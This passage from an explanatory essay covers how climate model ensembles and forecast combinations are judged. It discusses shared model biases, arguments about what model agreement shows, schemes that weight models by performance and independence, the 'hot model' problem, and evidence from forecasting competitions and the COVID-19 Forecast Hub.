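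The other method compares places instead of models. Pennell and Reichler correlated the 24 models' errors at one place with their errors at a distant one, and repeated this for many pairs of places. Such correlations scatter more widely when there are fewer independent models, so they could use the amount of scatter to estimate the effective number of independent models.

For the northern hemisphere, the 24 models were equivalent to about 7.5 independent models by the eigenvalue method and about 9 by the other method. The count was about two higher for the tropics. It also varied by quantity, from roughly 3 for some to 15 for others, and was lowest for quantities with smooth, large-scale errors, such as temperature high in the atmosphere. When Pennell and Reichler left the shared error in the maps, the eigenvalue method gave only three or four models. That lower figure is more relevant to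 the value of agreement as evidence, because an error that all the models share could make them agree on a wrong answer.

Copied code explained little of the overlap. Nine pairs of models were especially similar, and each pair came from one centre or shared code. But dropping six models that closely resembled others in the ensemble raised the effective number of models by less than 10%. Pennell and Reichler suggest that models resemble one another because modellers everywhere use similar grids, numerical methods and approximations. Framings of AI risk could overlap in the same way if their creators read each other's work, even without copying it.

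The study measured errors in the average climate of the recent past. Some other studies have found little connection between how well a model simulates that climate and how it simulates trends, so models with similar errors today might still have different errors in their projections for 2100. Pennell and Reichler think it more likely that the similarities carry over to projections and make their range too narrow.

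### Errors that most models share

Some shared errors have persisted through several generations of models. *Fresh Eyes on CMIP Model Biases* (Brown, Bischof and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of the sixth and earlier phases of CMIP ahead of CMIP7. CMIP models simulate water that is too warm in parts of the Southern Ocean and off the western coasts of the Americas and southern Africa, and too cold in the North Atlantic, the northwest Pacific and the Arabian Sea. The sea surface in sixth-phase models is also generally not salty enough.

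Researchers can explain many of these errors physically. They attribute the warm Southern Ocean mainly to errors in clouds and in the Atlantic's large-scale overturning circulation. In the eastern tropical oceans, the simulated winds are too weak and the water mixes too little vertically, so the surface stays too warm. Finer grids and better approximations have reduced many other biases, but these have persisted.

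Besides errors in average conditions, the models have biases in the spatial pattern of ocean warming. Brown and colleagues say these biases could limit the models' ability to reproduce the relation between global warming and climate sensitivity. Errors in where the ocean warms could therefore make projections of global warming too high or too low.

### What agreement would need to show

In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins gave the classic defence of relying on agreement among models, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Every model of an animal population contains false simplifications. Levins argued that if several models make different simplifications and still reach the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any of those simplifications.

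Climate models are not independent in any strict sense. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asked what would have to be true for their agreement to matter, and whether those conditions hold. She focused on hypotheses that scientists don't already consider very likely or very unlikely, such as those about how much a particular region will warm. She did not question whether greenhouse gases warm the planet.

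When all the models in an ensemble agree on a hypothesis, their shared answer is probably right if at least one of them is probably right about it. Scientists could justify that assumption by building an ensemble that covers the plausible models so thoroughly that it probably includes a good enough one. CMIP's voluntary membership doesn't ensure such coverage, and nobody knows the full range of plausible models. Scientists could also justify the assumption with a long record of similar predictions in which the truth fell within the ensemble's range, but no such record exists for projections of the late 21st century.

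By Bayes's theorem, agreement among models should raise confidence in a hypothesis if the models would be more likely to agree on it when it is true than when it is false. The increase is large only if they would be much more likely to. But Parker argues that today's models leave out some of the same processes and simplify others in the same way, so they could also agree on a false hypothesis.

Condorcet's jury theorem provides a different argument for greater confidence. It applies to jurors who answer a yes-or-no question independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. As the number of jurors grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100%. Suppose ten models are each right 60% of the time, and yes and no seem equally probable beforehand. One model's yes makes the odds 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. If the models are independent and all ten answer yes, the odds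 become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. If the ten are copies of one model, the odds stay at 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Climate models lie somewhere between these cases. To use the theorem, scientists would need to know how often each model is right about this kind of question and how strongly the models' errors are related.

Climate models are not random draws from a population of possible models, and their shared biases are evidence that such a population isn't centred on the truth. Standard sampling formulas for how close an average probably is to the truth assume both conditions, so they can't justify more confidence when the models agree.

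Parker's last argument is about the security of evidence, an idea she takes from the philosopher Kent Staley. A claim to have evidence is more secure if it would still hold if some of the assumptions behind it were false. For instance, a doctor who doubts a blood test can order a scan, which doesn't depend on the laboratory's chemicals. A second climate model provides such backup only if it doesn't rely on the same doubtful assumptions as the first, but many models share these assumptions.

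Parker called her findings disappointing. She concluded that none of these arguments lets scientists infer from the models' agreement that a hypothesis of this kind is likely or deserves significantly more confidence. Her findings don't imply that the projections are wrong, or that scientists have no other reasons to trust them.

### Replies to Parker

Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, replies that agreement can be strong evidence even when models are far from independent. The example also has ten models, each 1.5 times as likely to support a hypothesis if it is true as if it is false. To allow for shared errors, Dethier supposes that the models' agreement is explained five times as well if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. This lowers the odds in favor of the hypothesis from about 58 to 1, the figure for independent models, to about 12 to 1. Someone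 who began undecided should still be more than 90% confident in the hypothesis.

The example shows that moderate overlap doesn't make agreement worthless, but the factor of five is an assumption. With a factor of 58, the agreement would be worth nothing, and with a larger one it would count against the hypothesis. Dethier considers ensembles this bad unlikely because scientists test climate models thoroughly and because the models tend to disagree more when they are wrong. According to Dethier, Parker holds that the value of the models' results as evidence for these hypotheses is largely unknown. The persistent ocean biases are a reason for caution because they show that models can keep making the same error for decades, even where scientists can check them.

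Dethier's defence also covers only hypotheses that exclude each other, such as whether climate sensitivity is inside or outside the range from 1.5°C to 4.5°C. Agreement can't show whether the evidence favours that range or a wider one, such as 1°C to 5°C, because if every model's estimate falls inside the narrower range, it also falls inside the wider one. Dethier thinks many open questions in climate science involve hypotheses that, like these, can both be true. For those questions, the distribution of the models' results is more informative than the fact that they agree.

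Elisabeth Lloyd defends climate models on other grounds. *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models* (Lloyd 2010) examines how observations support them, and in later work she argues that they share a causal core. All of them include the physics by which greenhouse gases absorb heat radiated by the Earth and warm the air, but they approximate clouds, oceans and land differently. Many of these models reproduce the warming of the 20th century. Lloyd says this success is a good reason to trust the core if laboratory physics and field measurements also support the core and the approximations. In her view, the shared core is not a defect, and the differences around it help to show that the warming doesn't depend on one centre's way of representing clouds.

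Lloyd's argument supports the conclusion that more greenhouse gas will cause more warming. It is less useful for estimating how much warming, because the amount depends heavily on clouds and other processes outside the core. Dethier reads Lloyd as accepting that agreement alone can't confirm hypotheses about the future climate. Lloyd and Parker disagree less than they first appear to, since much of the support Lloyd describes comes from physics and observations.

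Jonah Schupbach and Eric Winsberg offer a more practical test. On their view, as Jebeile and Barberousse (2021) describe it in *Model spread and progress in climate modelling*, agreement raises confidence when the models differ in a way that can rule out a rival explanation of the result. Suppose 20 models with coarse grids all project less rain for a mountainous region, and a sceptic suggests that they do so because their grids flatten the mountains. The same projection from another coarse model would not answer this objection, but one from a fine-grid model would, because the sceptic would expect that model to give a different result. This holds even if the fine-grid model shares the rest of its code with one of the 20.

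This standard requires models to differ in a way that bears on a particular doubt. They need not be independent in every respect, and no real models are. The drawback is that someone has to think of the doubt first, so a process that every modeller has overlooked will not be considered as a rival explanation.

### Designing a better ensemble

If CMIP's membership is the problem, scientists could try to design an ensemble deliberately. Jebeile and Crucifix consider two ways to do this, each based on a different idea of what a climate model is.

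Scientists could treat a climate model as a set of interchangeable parts. They would list the available ocean models, atmosphere models, cloud formulas and so on, and treat every possible combination as one member of a population. Statisticians could then choose combinations that cover the population evenly, including its extremes. This would give a precise meaning to the complaint that CMIP is not a systematic sample.

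In practice, modellers who join a reputable ocean model to a reputable atmosphere model often get a poor simulation of the climate at first, and improving it takes long testing and adjustment. People also have to decide which combinations are acceptable. A single standard would make that decision transparent but might exclude the unusual models that the design was meant to include. The list could also only contain parts that someone has already invented. de Melo Viríssimo (2026), in *Is it possible to have confidence in climate information with structurally uncertain models?*, complains that scientists still use the term "structural uncertainty" without being clear about what it covers, which makes it harder to say what a designed ensemble should sample.

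Jebeile and Crucifix also suggest seeing a model as the accumulated judgment of the team that built it. An ensemble is then like a panel of experts, and one can ask who is missing from it. For example, few African scientists work on the teams that develop climate models, and this has weakened the assessment of Africa's future climate. The comparison also helps distinguish harmless overlap from harmful overlap. It's fine if all the experts accept the conservation of energy, but more worrying if they have all adopted the same rough formula for clouds, or if they adjust their models until the results look like everyone else's. The climate scientist Reto Knutti suspects that modellers feel drawn towards the consensus, though he says this is hard to confirm.

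Jebeile and Crucifix recommend using both ideas. The world's modelling centres would coordinate so that their models contained different parts, preferably ones that might lead to conflicting projections. Each team would still adjust its own model by its own judgment. These aims conflict because coordination limits what a team can choose. The proposal is untested, and centres would sometimes have to accept a less accurate model to make the ensemble more informative.

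### Why a wider spread can accompany progress

Climate models' projections have not converged, although one might expect them to if the models are improving. Jebeile and Barberousse report that climate sensitivity ranged from 2.1°C to 4.7°C in CMIP's fifth phase and from 1.8°C to 5.6°C in its sixth.

They explain this by distinguishing the well-understood parts of a model, such as conservation of energy, from poorly understood parts that can strongly amplify or dampen warming, such as clouds and the carbon cycle. Faster computers have allowed modellers to add more of the poorly understood parts. When every model omits a process, they all agree that its effect is zero. Once modellers add it, each team represents it differently, and the results spread out to reflect uncertainty that already existed but that the earlier ensemble didn't measure.

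Jebeile and Barberousse also argue that independent models are more useful than converging ones. They borrow an analogy from the climate scientist Gab Abramowitz, in which someone estimates where a hilltop is by averaging the positions of several climbers. If the climbers are all on the same slope, the average will be off to one side, even if they are all close to the top. Climbers scattered around the hill can give a better estimate even when they are further from the top.

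A wide spread isn't always a good sign, though. In a 2022 draft of their study of model families, Kuma and colleagues noted that several sixth-phase models gave a much higher climate sensitivity than the IPCC's assessment, which drew on several kinds of evidence. Some of the extra spread may therefore come from models that are too sensitive. Jebeile and Barberousse themselves say that a large increase in spread would have been a serious warning. They also judge progress by how closely the models match observations, how many variables they simulate accurately, and whether they fit what scientists know about the climate from other sources.

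## Should models with a better record count for more?

Until 2021, climate scientists usually gave every model in an ensemble the same weight, even models they had good reason to doubt. They called this "model democracy" or "one model, one vote". It became hard to defend when several models in CMIP's sixth phase projected much more warming than other evidence supported, and the IPCC stopped using it for global temperature. A 2026 study suggests that the IPCC then favoured the cooler models too much, because natural variations had reduced the warming that scientists used to evaluate the models.

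### What equal votes assume

Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, list four assumptions behind giving every model equal weight: the models are reasonably independent, they are equally plausible, they surround the truth, and their range matches the real uncertainty. None of these strictly holds. The models share code and biases, and some simulate the present climate much worse than others. Their range may be too wide, for example if someone added a model of Venus, or too narrow, if they all leave out the same process.

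Climate scientists kept weighting models equally mainly because they couldn't agree on a better method. They can't weight models by their success as weather forecasters do. Forecasters soon find out how accurate each forecast was, whereas a model that matches today's climate well may still be wrong about 2100. Relying on a few favoured models could also give a biased or overconfident result, and some people thought it inappropriate for an international assessment to exclude models.

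Knutti and colleagues reply that no model is best at everything, so scientists should ask which models are adequate for predicting a particular quantity. Some models, for example, simulate almost no September Arctic sea ice in today's climate. Scientists can't use these models to predict when the ice will disappear, but the models may still be useful for other questions.

### Why some models ran hot

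Climate sensitivity measures the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Scientists also use the transient climate response, which is the warming at the moment of doubling in the CMIP experiment that raises carbon dioxide by 1% a year, or after about 70 years. The transient response is smaller than the climate sensitivity because the deep ocean is still absorbing heat, and it is a better guide to warming this century.

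In 2021, the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. Climate modeller Gavin Schmidt's *#NotAllModels* (2021) compared 50 sixth-phase models with these ranges. Only 23 had sensitivities in the likely range, and eight were above 5°C. Modelling centres were still adding models at the time, and ClimateForesight's *The “hot model” problem* puts the count above 5°C at 10 out of 55.

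Most of Schmidt's eight hot models came from highly respected groups, including Britain's Hadley Centre and the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. They also reproduced today's average climate very well, so grading models on general realism would not have identified them.

Clouds were a large part of the cause. In the hot models, cloud changes caused by warming amplify it more than in earlier models, particularly over the Southern Ocean. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) also mentions the models' formulas for aerosols, the small particles in the air that affect sunlight and clouds.

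ISIMIP's *Too Hot To Be True* (2022), a presentation for researchers who model the effects of climate change, lists several kinds of evidence against very high sensitivities: ancient climates, measurements of surface temperature and ocean heat, and models of individual physical processes. Ancient climates are especially useful because modellers have mostly adjusted their models to fit the recent past.

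### How the IPCC ended equal votes

Weighting the models equally had done little harm in the previous round, because the fifth-phase models' range of sensitivities was close to the range that scientists supported on other grounds. Schmidt considers this a coincidence. In the sixth phase the two ranges no longer matched, and a plain average would have projected too much warming.

For its 2021 report, the IPCC calculated future global temperature in two ways. It adjusted the sixth-phase projections to fit observed warming, using methods from three publications. It also used an emulator, a very simple climate model that can be set to reproduce any chosen sensitivity. The IPCC set the emulator to match its own estimates of climate sensitivity and the transient response, which drew on all the kinds of evidence. It then averaged the two sets of ranges. According to the magazine Reason, the changes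 lowered projected temperatures by 0.2°C to 0.7°C, depending on the emissions scenario.

The hot models were still useful for the IPCC's maps of the world at 1.5°C, 2°C and 4°C of warming. For these maps, the IPCC could take each model's climate from the year the model reached that level of warming. A model that reaches 4°C too early may still give a reasonable picture of rainfall in a world that is 4°C warmer.

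In *Climate simulations*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather, Marvel, Schmidt and two colleagues (2022) asked other researchers to follow the IPCC's example. Many studies still averaged all the models. One example, cited by ClimateForesight, is a paper on the extinction of ocean species in which the sixth-phase models averaged 18°C of warming by 2300 under high emissions.

Following the IPCC's example is harder for people who study the effects of warming. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models*, by the same authors, explains that the IPCC's adjusted projections don't include the daily extremes or local rainfall they need. Zeke Hausfather, the lead author, suggests comparing models at fixed levels of warming, as the IPCC's maps do. He says 4°C of warming has very similar effects on most systems whenever it arrives. If the speed of warming matters, as it does for a city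 deciding when to raise its flood defences, he suggests using only models whose sensitivity is within the likely range.

So a model's weight should depend on the question. The hot models should get little weight in estimates of how soon the world will reach 4°C, but excluding them from a study of what happens at 4°C could throw away useful information.

### A formula for fit and independence

The scheme that Knutti and colleagues proposed in 2017 gives each model a weight that rises with its fit to observations and falls with its similarity to other models. For model *i*, the weight is

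*wᵢ* = exp(−*Dᵢ*² / *a*²) / (1 + the sum of exp(−*Sᵢⱼ*² / *b*²) over every other model *j*)

*Dᵢ* is the distance between model *i* and the observations, for example the root-mean-square difference between simulated and observed temperatures. *Sᵢⱼ* is the distance between models *i* and *j*. The constants *a* and *b* set how quickly the weight changes with each distance. Scientists calculate a weight for every model, then scale the weights so that they add up to 1.

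The function exp(−*x*) is 1 when *x* is zero and shrinks towards zero as *x* grows, so the numerator is 1 for a model that matches the observations perfectly and near zero for one that matches them very poorly. The denominator is roughly the number of times the model appears in the ensemble. It is about 1 for a model with no close relatives and exactly 2 for a model with one identical copy and no other relatives. Each copy then gets half the weight, so adding the duplicate doesn't change the result.

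In an example with three models, both constants are set to 1. Models A and B are near copies, 0.1 apart, and both project 4°C of warming. Model C is 1.5 from each of them and projects 2°C. If all three are at a distance of 1 from the observations, each has a numerator of exp(−1), or 0.37. The denominator is 1 + 0.99 + 0.11 = 2.10 for A and for B, and 1 + 0.11 + 0.11 = 1.21 for C (the terms are rounded). If C is instead 1.5 from the observations, its numerator falls to 0.11.

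| Weighting | Model A | Model B | Model C | Projected warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.3°C |
| Formula, all three fit equally well | 27% | 27% | 46% | 3.1°C |
| Formula, C fits less well | 40% | 40% | 20% | 3.6°C |

If every model has equal weight, the two near copies together count twice as much as C. The formula removes most of that advantage when the models fit the observations equally well, but C loses more than half its weight when its distance from the observations rises from 1 to 1.5.

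If two teams work independently and both get close to the truth, their models will be similar, and the similarity penalty will unfairly treat them partly as copies. Knutti and colleagues thought this was a minor problem for their own data, because duplicate models were much closer to each other than typical models were to the observations.

### Choosing how strict to be

The constant *a* matters most. If it is very large, every model gets nearly the same fit score, so the weights depend almost entirely on the penalty for copies. If it is very small, one or two models get almost all the weight.

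To choose *a*, Knutti and colleagues used a perfect model test. They treated one model as the real climate, weighted the other models by how well they matched its simulated past, and checked whether the weighted range contained its simulated future. They repeated this with each model in turn. A 90% range should contain the simulated future about 90% of the time, but for Arctic sea ice it did so too rarely when *a* was below 0.37. Models closely related to the one treated as real made the test too easy. When the test included only one model from each institution, the minimum acceptable *a* rose to 0.57, which would make the projected ranges about 20% wider.

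Arctic sea ice is a good case for weighting because some models are plainly unsuitable. Some simulate almost no September ice today, and others project more ice in 2100 than the real Arctic has now. Knutti and colleagues graded the models on the average extent of September ice, its trend, average monthly temperatures and year-to-year variation in temperature. With moderate emissions, the weighted models projected between zero and about 4 million square kilometres of September ice in 2100, and pointed to a nearly ice-free Arctic. The range of the unweighted models was too wide to support a conclusion.

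The test shows that weighting works if reality behaves like one of the models. It can't reveal an error that all the models share, because the pretend climate has the same error. Checking weighted projections against later observations would be much more convincing, but Knutti and colleagues say this is rarely possible. Records up to 1990, for instance, are too short and noisy to set good weights, and modellers already know what has happened since.

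They also warned against grading models on the sea-ice trend alone. Natural variability may have caused part of the recent decline, so a model could match the trend by responding too strongly to greenhouse gases. The same problem later affected estimates of global warming, in the opposite direction.

### The 2026 reassessment

The IPCC's adjustment relied partly on an emergent constraint. Scientists plot each model's simulated warming over recent decades against its transient climate response. Models that warmed faster usually have a higher response, so the points lie close to a line. Scientists then use the line to find the most probable response for the warming actually observed. Almost all such studies had ruled out the models that warm fastest. The IPCC estimated the transient response at 1.8°C, with a range of 1.2°C to 2.4°C.

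A leading study behind the IPCC's adjustment used observed warming from 1981 to 2014. In those decades, the eastern Pacific often cooled, as it does during La Niña, and this slowed the rise in global temperature. In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such effects. They used repeated runs of the same models, in which the difference between a single run and the average of that model's runs is natural variability. They fitted a statistical formula that estimates this difference from a map of the year's surface temperatures. They then applied the formula to maps of real temperatures and subtracted the result from the observed record.

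By this estimate, natural variability had reduced the observed warming between 1981 and 2014 by 0.026°C per decade. Correcting for this small effect raised the estimated transient response by about 0.2°C, and adding the years up to 2024 raised it further. Gyuleva and colleagues concluded that the earlier estimates had been about 0.3°C too low. Gergana Gyuleva called the choice of years "really bad luck" (Aris, 2026, *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say*).

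They also graded the models on the Earth's energy imbalance, which is the energy the planet takes in minus the energy it releases. IGCC (2026), an annual update on the state of the climate, finds that the imbalance has more than doubled in two decades. Models simulate fairly similar trends in the total imbalance, perhaps because modellers adjust them to match it. They differ much more in how the trend divides between absorbed sunlight and heat escaping to space. In models with a high transient response, changes in clouds and melting ice let the planet absorb much more sunlight, while the warmer surface sends more heat out. Satellites have measured both flows since 2001.

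| Evidence | Best estimate of the transient response |
|---|---|
| Surface warming, 1981–2024, unfiltered | 1.7°C |
| Surface warming, 1981–2024, with natural variability removed | 1.8°C |
| Surface warming, 2001–2024, with natural variability removed | 2.0°C |
| Satellite energy measurements, 2001–2024 | 2.4°C |

These results conflict, and even after the filtering, no model matched both the warming since 1981 and the energy measurements. When Gyuleva and colleagues used 2001 to 2024 for both, one family of models matched both. They based their range of 1.9°C to 2.6°C on the overlap between the temperature and energy results. Aris gives their best estimate as 2.25°C, the middle of that range and 25% above the IPCC's figure.

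Gyuleva and colleagues chose the upper end of the range partly by judgment. The longer temperature record would have given 2.3°C, which they describe as the statistically cautious choice. They preferred 2.6°C because recent warming has been closer to that of the faster-warming models, and they had no evidence to rule out the higher value. An upper end of 2.3°C would put the middle of the range at 2.1°C, still well above 1.8°C.

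The study finds that scientists can no longer easily exclude all the high-sensitivity models, but its range still leaves out the most responsive ones, which have a transient response of nearly 3°C. This is a weaker conclusion than Aris's opening claim that the discarded models "were right".

### How firm the new estimate is

The new method still takes its estimate from a line through the models' results, so it assumes the models don't all share a large bias. Gyuleva and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers found such a bias in the pattern of ocean warming up to 2014. They argue that their filtering removes some of its effect, and that it isn't clear whether the mismatch has continued since then. The real distribution of aerosols may also have differed from the one in the simulations.

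Other scientists are interested but cautious. In Aris's report, Drew Shindell of Duke University calls the filtering valuable but isn't yet convinced that trends in radiation are a good way to grade models. Steven Sherwood of the University of New South Wales finds the conclusion plausible and says a better answer will require better models. He also expects the steep warming of the last few years to raise estimates whichever method scientists use. Gyuleva herself says the results need confirmation from other evidence.

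*Constraints on climate change stabilization based on observations of Earth's energy imbalance* provides some support. Like the first study, it combines surface temperatures with measurements of the imbalance. It finds that the planet is very unlikely to start gaining heat more slowly before the early 2040s, even with low emissions. The unadjusted models put that date more than ten years earlier. But the two studies rely on the same kinds of measurement, and this one also calls for more work on what has caused the recent trend.

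The cause matters because the case for the higher figures depends on recent decades being a good guide to the future. RealClimate (2026), a site run by climate scientists, reports no detectable acceleration in the raw global temperature record, but an acceleration appears after scientists remove the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun. Until they know what is causing it, they can't be confident that it will last.

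### Weights from a short record

A model's score depends on both how good the model is and chance variation in the weather during the years used to test it. Averaging many runs of the model removes the chance variation from its output, but not from the observations, because there is only one real record. The choice of years can even change which models look best. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* finds that older generations of models better match the rate of warming since 1970, while the newer CMIP6 models better match the last two decades.

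A model can also match the record for the wrong reason. In Cael's study, the simple model that best matched the temperature record had a feedback that changed with temperature in the opposite direction from the feedback in full climate models. Cael thinks the recent pattern of ocean warming probably explains this. A match is also weaker evidence if modellers adjusted their model to produce it. Schmidt notes that the developers of at least one hot model did this.

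The IPCC had faced this problem in its previous report, where it adjusted only the sea ice projection to fit observations. Schmidt says the adjustment turned out to fit the record too closely and didn't properly allow for natural variability.

These failures don't justify equal weighting. An equal average of the sixth-phase models would depend on how many versions each centre submitted, and it would include models that conflict with evidence from ancient climates. A better response is to weight models less strictly. In the three-model example, suppose C is as good as the others but an unlucky record makes its distance from the observations 1.5 instead of 1. Its weight drops from 46% to 20% with *a* set to 1, but only to 39% with *a* set to 2. The drawback is that a model that really is worse also keeps more of its weight.

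Knutti and colleagues recommend publishing the unweighted results alongside the weighted ones and checking whether the answer changes with other years, datasets or measures of fit. If it does, the weights are probably too strict. They add that weighting models by grades unrelated to the projection is like weighting them at random, which does little harm in a large ensemble but can distort a small one. Statistical forecasters often find it hard to improve on equal weights for similar reasons.

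Bad luck is less likely to distort the penalty for similarity, because scientists can compare two models with each other without knowing what the real climate did. People could likewise check whether two framings of AI risk are near copies.

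## When does combining forecasts improve them?

People who forecast air travel, epidemics or hurricanes soon find out how wrong they were, unlike scientists who project the climate of 2100. These forecasters can measure the size of each model's errors and how strongly different models' errors are correlated, then calculate how much weight to give each model.

### The best weight for two forecasts

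Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, weighting each set by its past errors. They found that the combined forecasts could have a lower mean squared error than either set. Even a plain average had a mean squared error of 150, compared with 196 and 188 for the two sets, according to their table as reproduced in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026).

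To find the best weight, suppose that neither forecast is biased, so that each one's errors average out to zero over time. Let *s*₁ be the typical size (standard deviation) of the better forecast's errors, *s*₂ that of the weaker forecast's errors, and *r* the correlation between the two. If the weaker forecast gets a weight of *w* and the better one gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined error is

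*V* = (1 − *w*)²*s*₁² + *w*²*s*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rs*₁*s*₂.

As *w* changes, *V* traces a U-shaped curve, which is lowest where its slope is zero. Setting the derivative to zero and solving for *w* gives

*w* = (*s*₁² − *rs*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*rs*₁*s*₂).

If two forecasts have uncorrelated errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the weaker forecast should get a weight of 0.2. The combined error variance is then 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, compared with 1 for the better forecast alone. Adding the weaker forecast therefore removes a fifth of the error variance, even though its errors are twice as large. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the numerator of the weight is 1 − 1 = 0, so the weaker forecast should get no weight.

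| Error correlation | Best weight for the weaker forecast | Error variance with the best weight | Error variance of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

### When a weaker forecast helps

The best weight for the weaker forecast is above zero only if

*r* < *s*₁ / *s*₂.

For combining two forecasts to help, the correlation between their errors has to be below the ratio of the smaller error size to the larger. When the correlation equals that ratio, the weaker forecast is like the better one with unrelated noise added, so it contributes no new information.

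When the correlation is above the ratio, the formula gives the weaker forecast a negative weight. In the last row of the table, the weaker forecast tends to miss in the same direction as the better one, but by more. If the better forecast is 103 and the weaker one is 106, the truth is probably below 103, and the best combination is 102. This works only if the forecaster knows the correlation accurately, because overestimating it will push a good forecast away from the truth.

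Combining two equally accurate forecasts helps unless their errors are identical. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is typical of climate models, averaging the forecasts cuts the error variance by a quarter.

Including a worse forecast is riskier with a plain average. If the errors are uncorrelated, the average beats the better forecast only when the weaker one's errors are less than 1.73 times as large. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.30 times. In the example above, where the ratio is 2, the plain average is always worse than the better forecast alone. Similarly, averaging a careful framing of AI risk with a much cruder one could give a worse estimate than the careful framing alone.

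### Why equal weights are hard to beat

With the right weights, a combination of unbiased forecasts can't have a larger error variance than its best member. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and reports that calculated weights often don't beat equal ones. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle, because theory suggests that calculated weights should do better.

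Equal weights can be hard to improve on, largely because forecasters have to estimate error sizes and correlations from past errors, and a short record gives poor estimates. Even the best weights may gain very little. Suppose two forecasts have uncorrelated errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2. The best weights, 59% and 41%, give an error variance of 0.59, compared with 0.61 for equal weights.

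Suppose a forecaster estimates the weights from ten past errors of each forecast. Even if she knows that the errors are uncorrelated and normally distributed, her estimated weights will be inaccurate enough to raise the expected variance to about 0.64, which is worse than equal weights. She needs roughly 30 past errors of each forecast to beat a plain average, and with 100 the variance only falls to 0.60.

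The weights are harder to estimate when there are more forecasts. The formula needs two error sizes and one correlation for two forecasts, but 28 error sizes and 378 correlations for 28 forecasts. The right weights can also change, for instance when a recession or a new policy makes a previously reliable model unreliable. So even forecasters who can score their models against outcomes often find the scores too noisy to use.

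Wang and colleagues emphasise that equally weighted forecasts should be both accurate and diverse. Ideally they would fall on opposite sides of the truth, but this is rare because forecasters usually use overlapping information and similar methods. Some people who combine forecasts use the median, or drop the highest and lowest before averaging, so that one extreme forecast can't pull the result far. Studies disagree about whether the mean or the median is more accurate.

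Calculated weights sometimes produce more accurate forecasts than a plain average. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of estimating weights on a large collection of forecasts. Two were more accurate overall than the individual methods and the plain average.

Forecasters who see results quickly can also correct errors that combining does not remove. In the airline example, the average's errors tended to persist from one month to the next. Adjusting each combined forecast by half of the previous month's error reduced the mean squared error from 150 to 103.

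### Forecasting competitions

In the M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, entrants forecast the next values of many series of numbers, such as sales or economic statistics. The organisers compare the forecasts with values they had held back, so entrants can't adjust their methods to fit the answers.

The first competition, published in 1982, used 1,001 time series, and a plain average of several methods beat the individual methods. A follow-up found that averaging more methods improved accuracy and made the result depend less on which ones the forecaster chose.

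The M4 competition in 2018 had 100,000 series and attracted much more elaborate entries, including some based on machine learning, but simple combinations were still competitive. According to Wang and colleagues, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall for forecasts of a single value. So forecasters could get close to the best methods with very little effort, though not match them.

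The M5 forecasting competition in 2020 used sales data from Walmart stores. The most accurate entry combined sophisticated methods with simple averaging by giving equal weight to the forecasts of several machine-learning models.

The competitions are strong evidence because they cover so many cases. But most of the series continue patterns visible in their own past, which the methods can learn from. There is no such series to use when forecasting an event that has never happened.

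### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

An epidemic is a harder test because people change their behaviour in response to it, and sometimes in response to the forecasts. In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Research groups, companies and individuals submitted forecasts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths. Each week, the Hub combined them into an ensemble, which the CDC used in its public communications.

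In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) assessed forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. They compared 28 models, including the ensemble and two deliberately naive models, in 55 places: the 50 states, four other jurisdictions and the country as a whole. In total, they scored more than 550,000 predictions.

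The forecasts were ranges with probabilities attached rather than single numbers, so Cramer and colleagues scored them with the weighted interval score. It penalises a forecast for wide ranges and for outcomes that fall outside them.

The ensemble outperformed every contributing model overall. The models' accuracy varied a lot, both between models and over time, while the ensemble's was more consistent. Someone who picked the model with the best recent record could easily have picked one that was about to do badly.

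The models were fairly diverse. Ten used data on hospitalisations, nine used data on people's movements, and seven assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. However, nearly all used reported cases, so a fault in those reports could have skewed most of the forecasts at once.

The teams also didn't all answer quite the same question. The Hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every way policy and behaviour might change, but most teams assumed a particular course. The ensemble did well anyway, perhaps because the forecasts covered too short a period for these assumptions to matter much. Estimates of AI risk over decades can differ much more because of their assumptions about regulation or deployment.

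### A new kind of hurricane model

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast of each storm's track and intensity every six hours, for up to five days ahead. Its forecasters consult many models, most of which simulate the atmosphere with the equations of physics. They also use combinations of models, called consensus aids. For Atlantic storm tracks, one aid, TVCA, is a plain average of several models. Another, HCCA, weights its members by past performance and is meant to correct their biases.

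In 2025, the Center began using AI-based models in its real-time work, including one from Google DeepMind. Developers trained that model on decades of past weather and storms, and it forecasts from the patterns it learned instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere. Its main forecast is the average of 50 runs, so it is also an ensemble, but of one model rather than several differently built ones.

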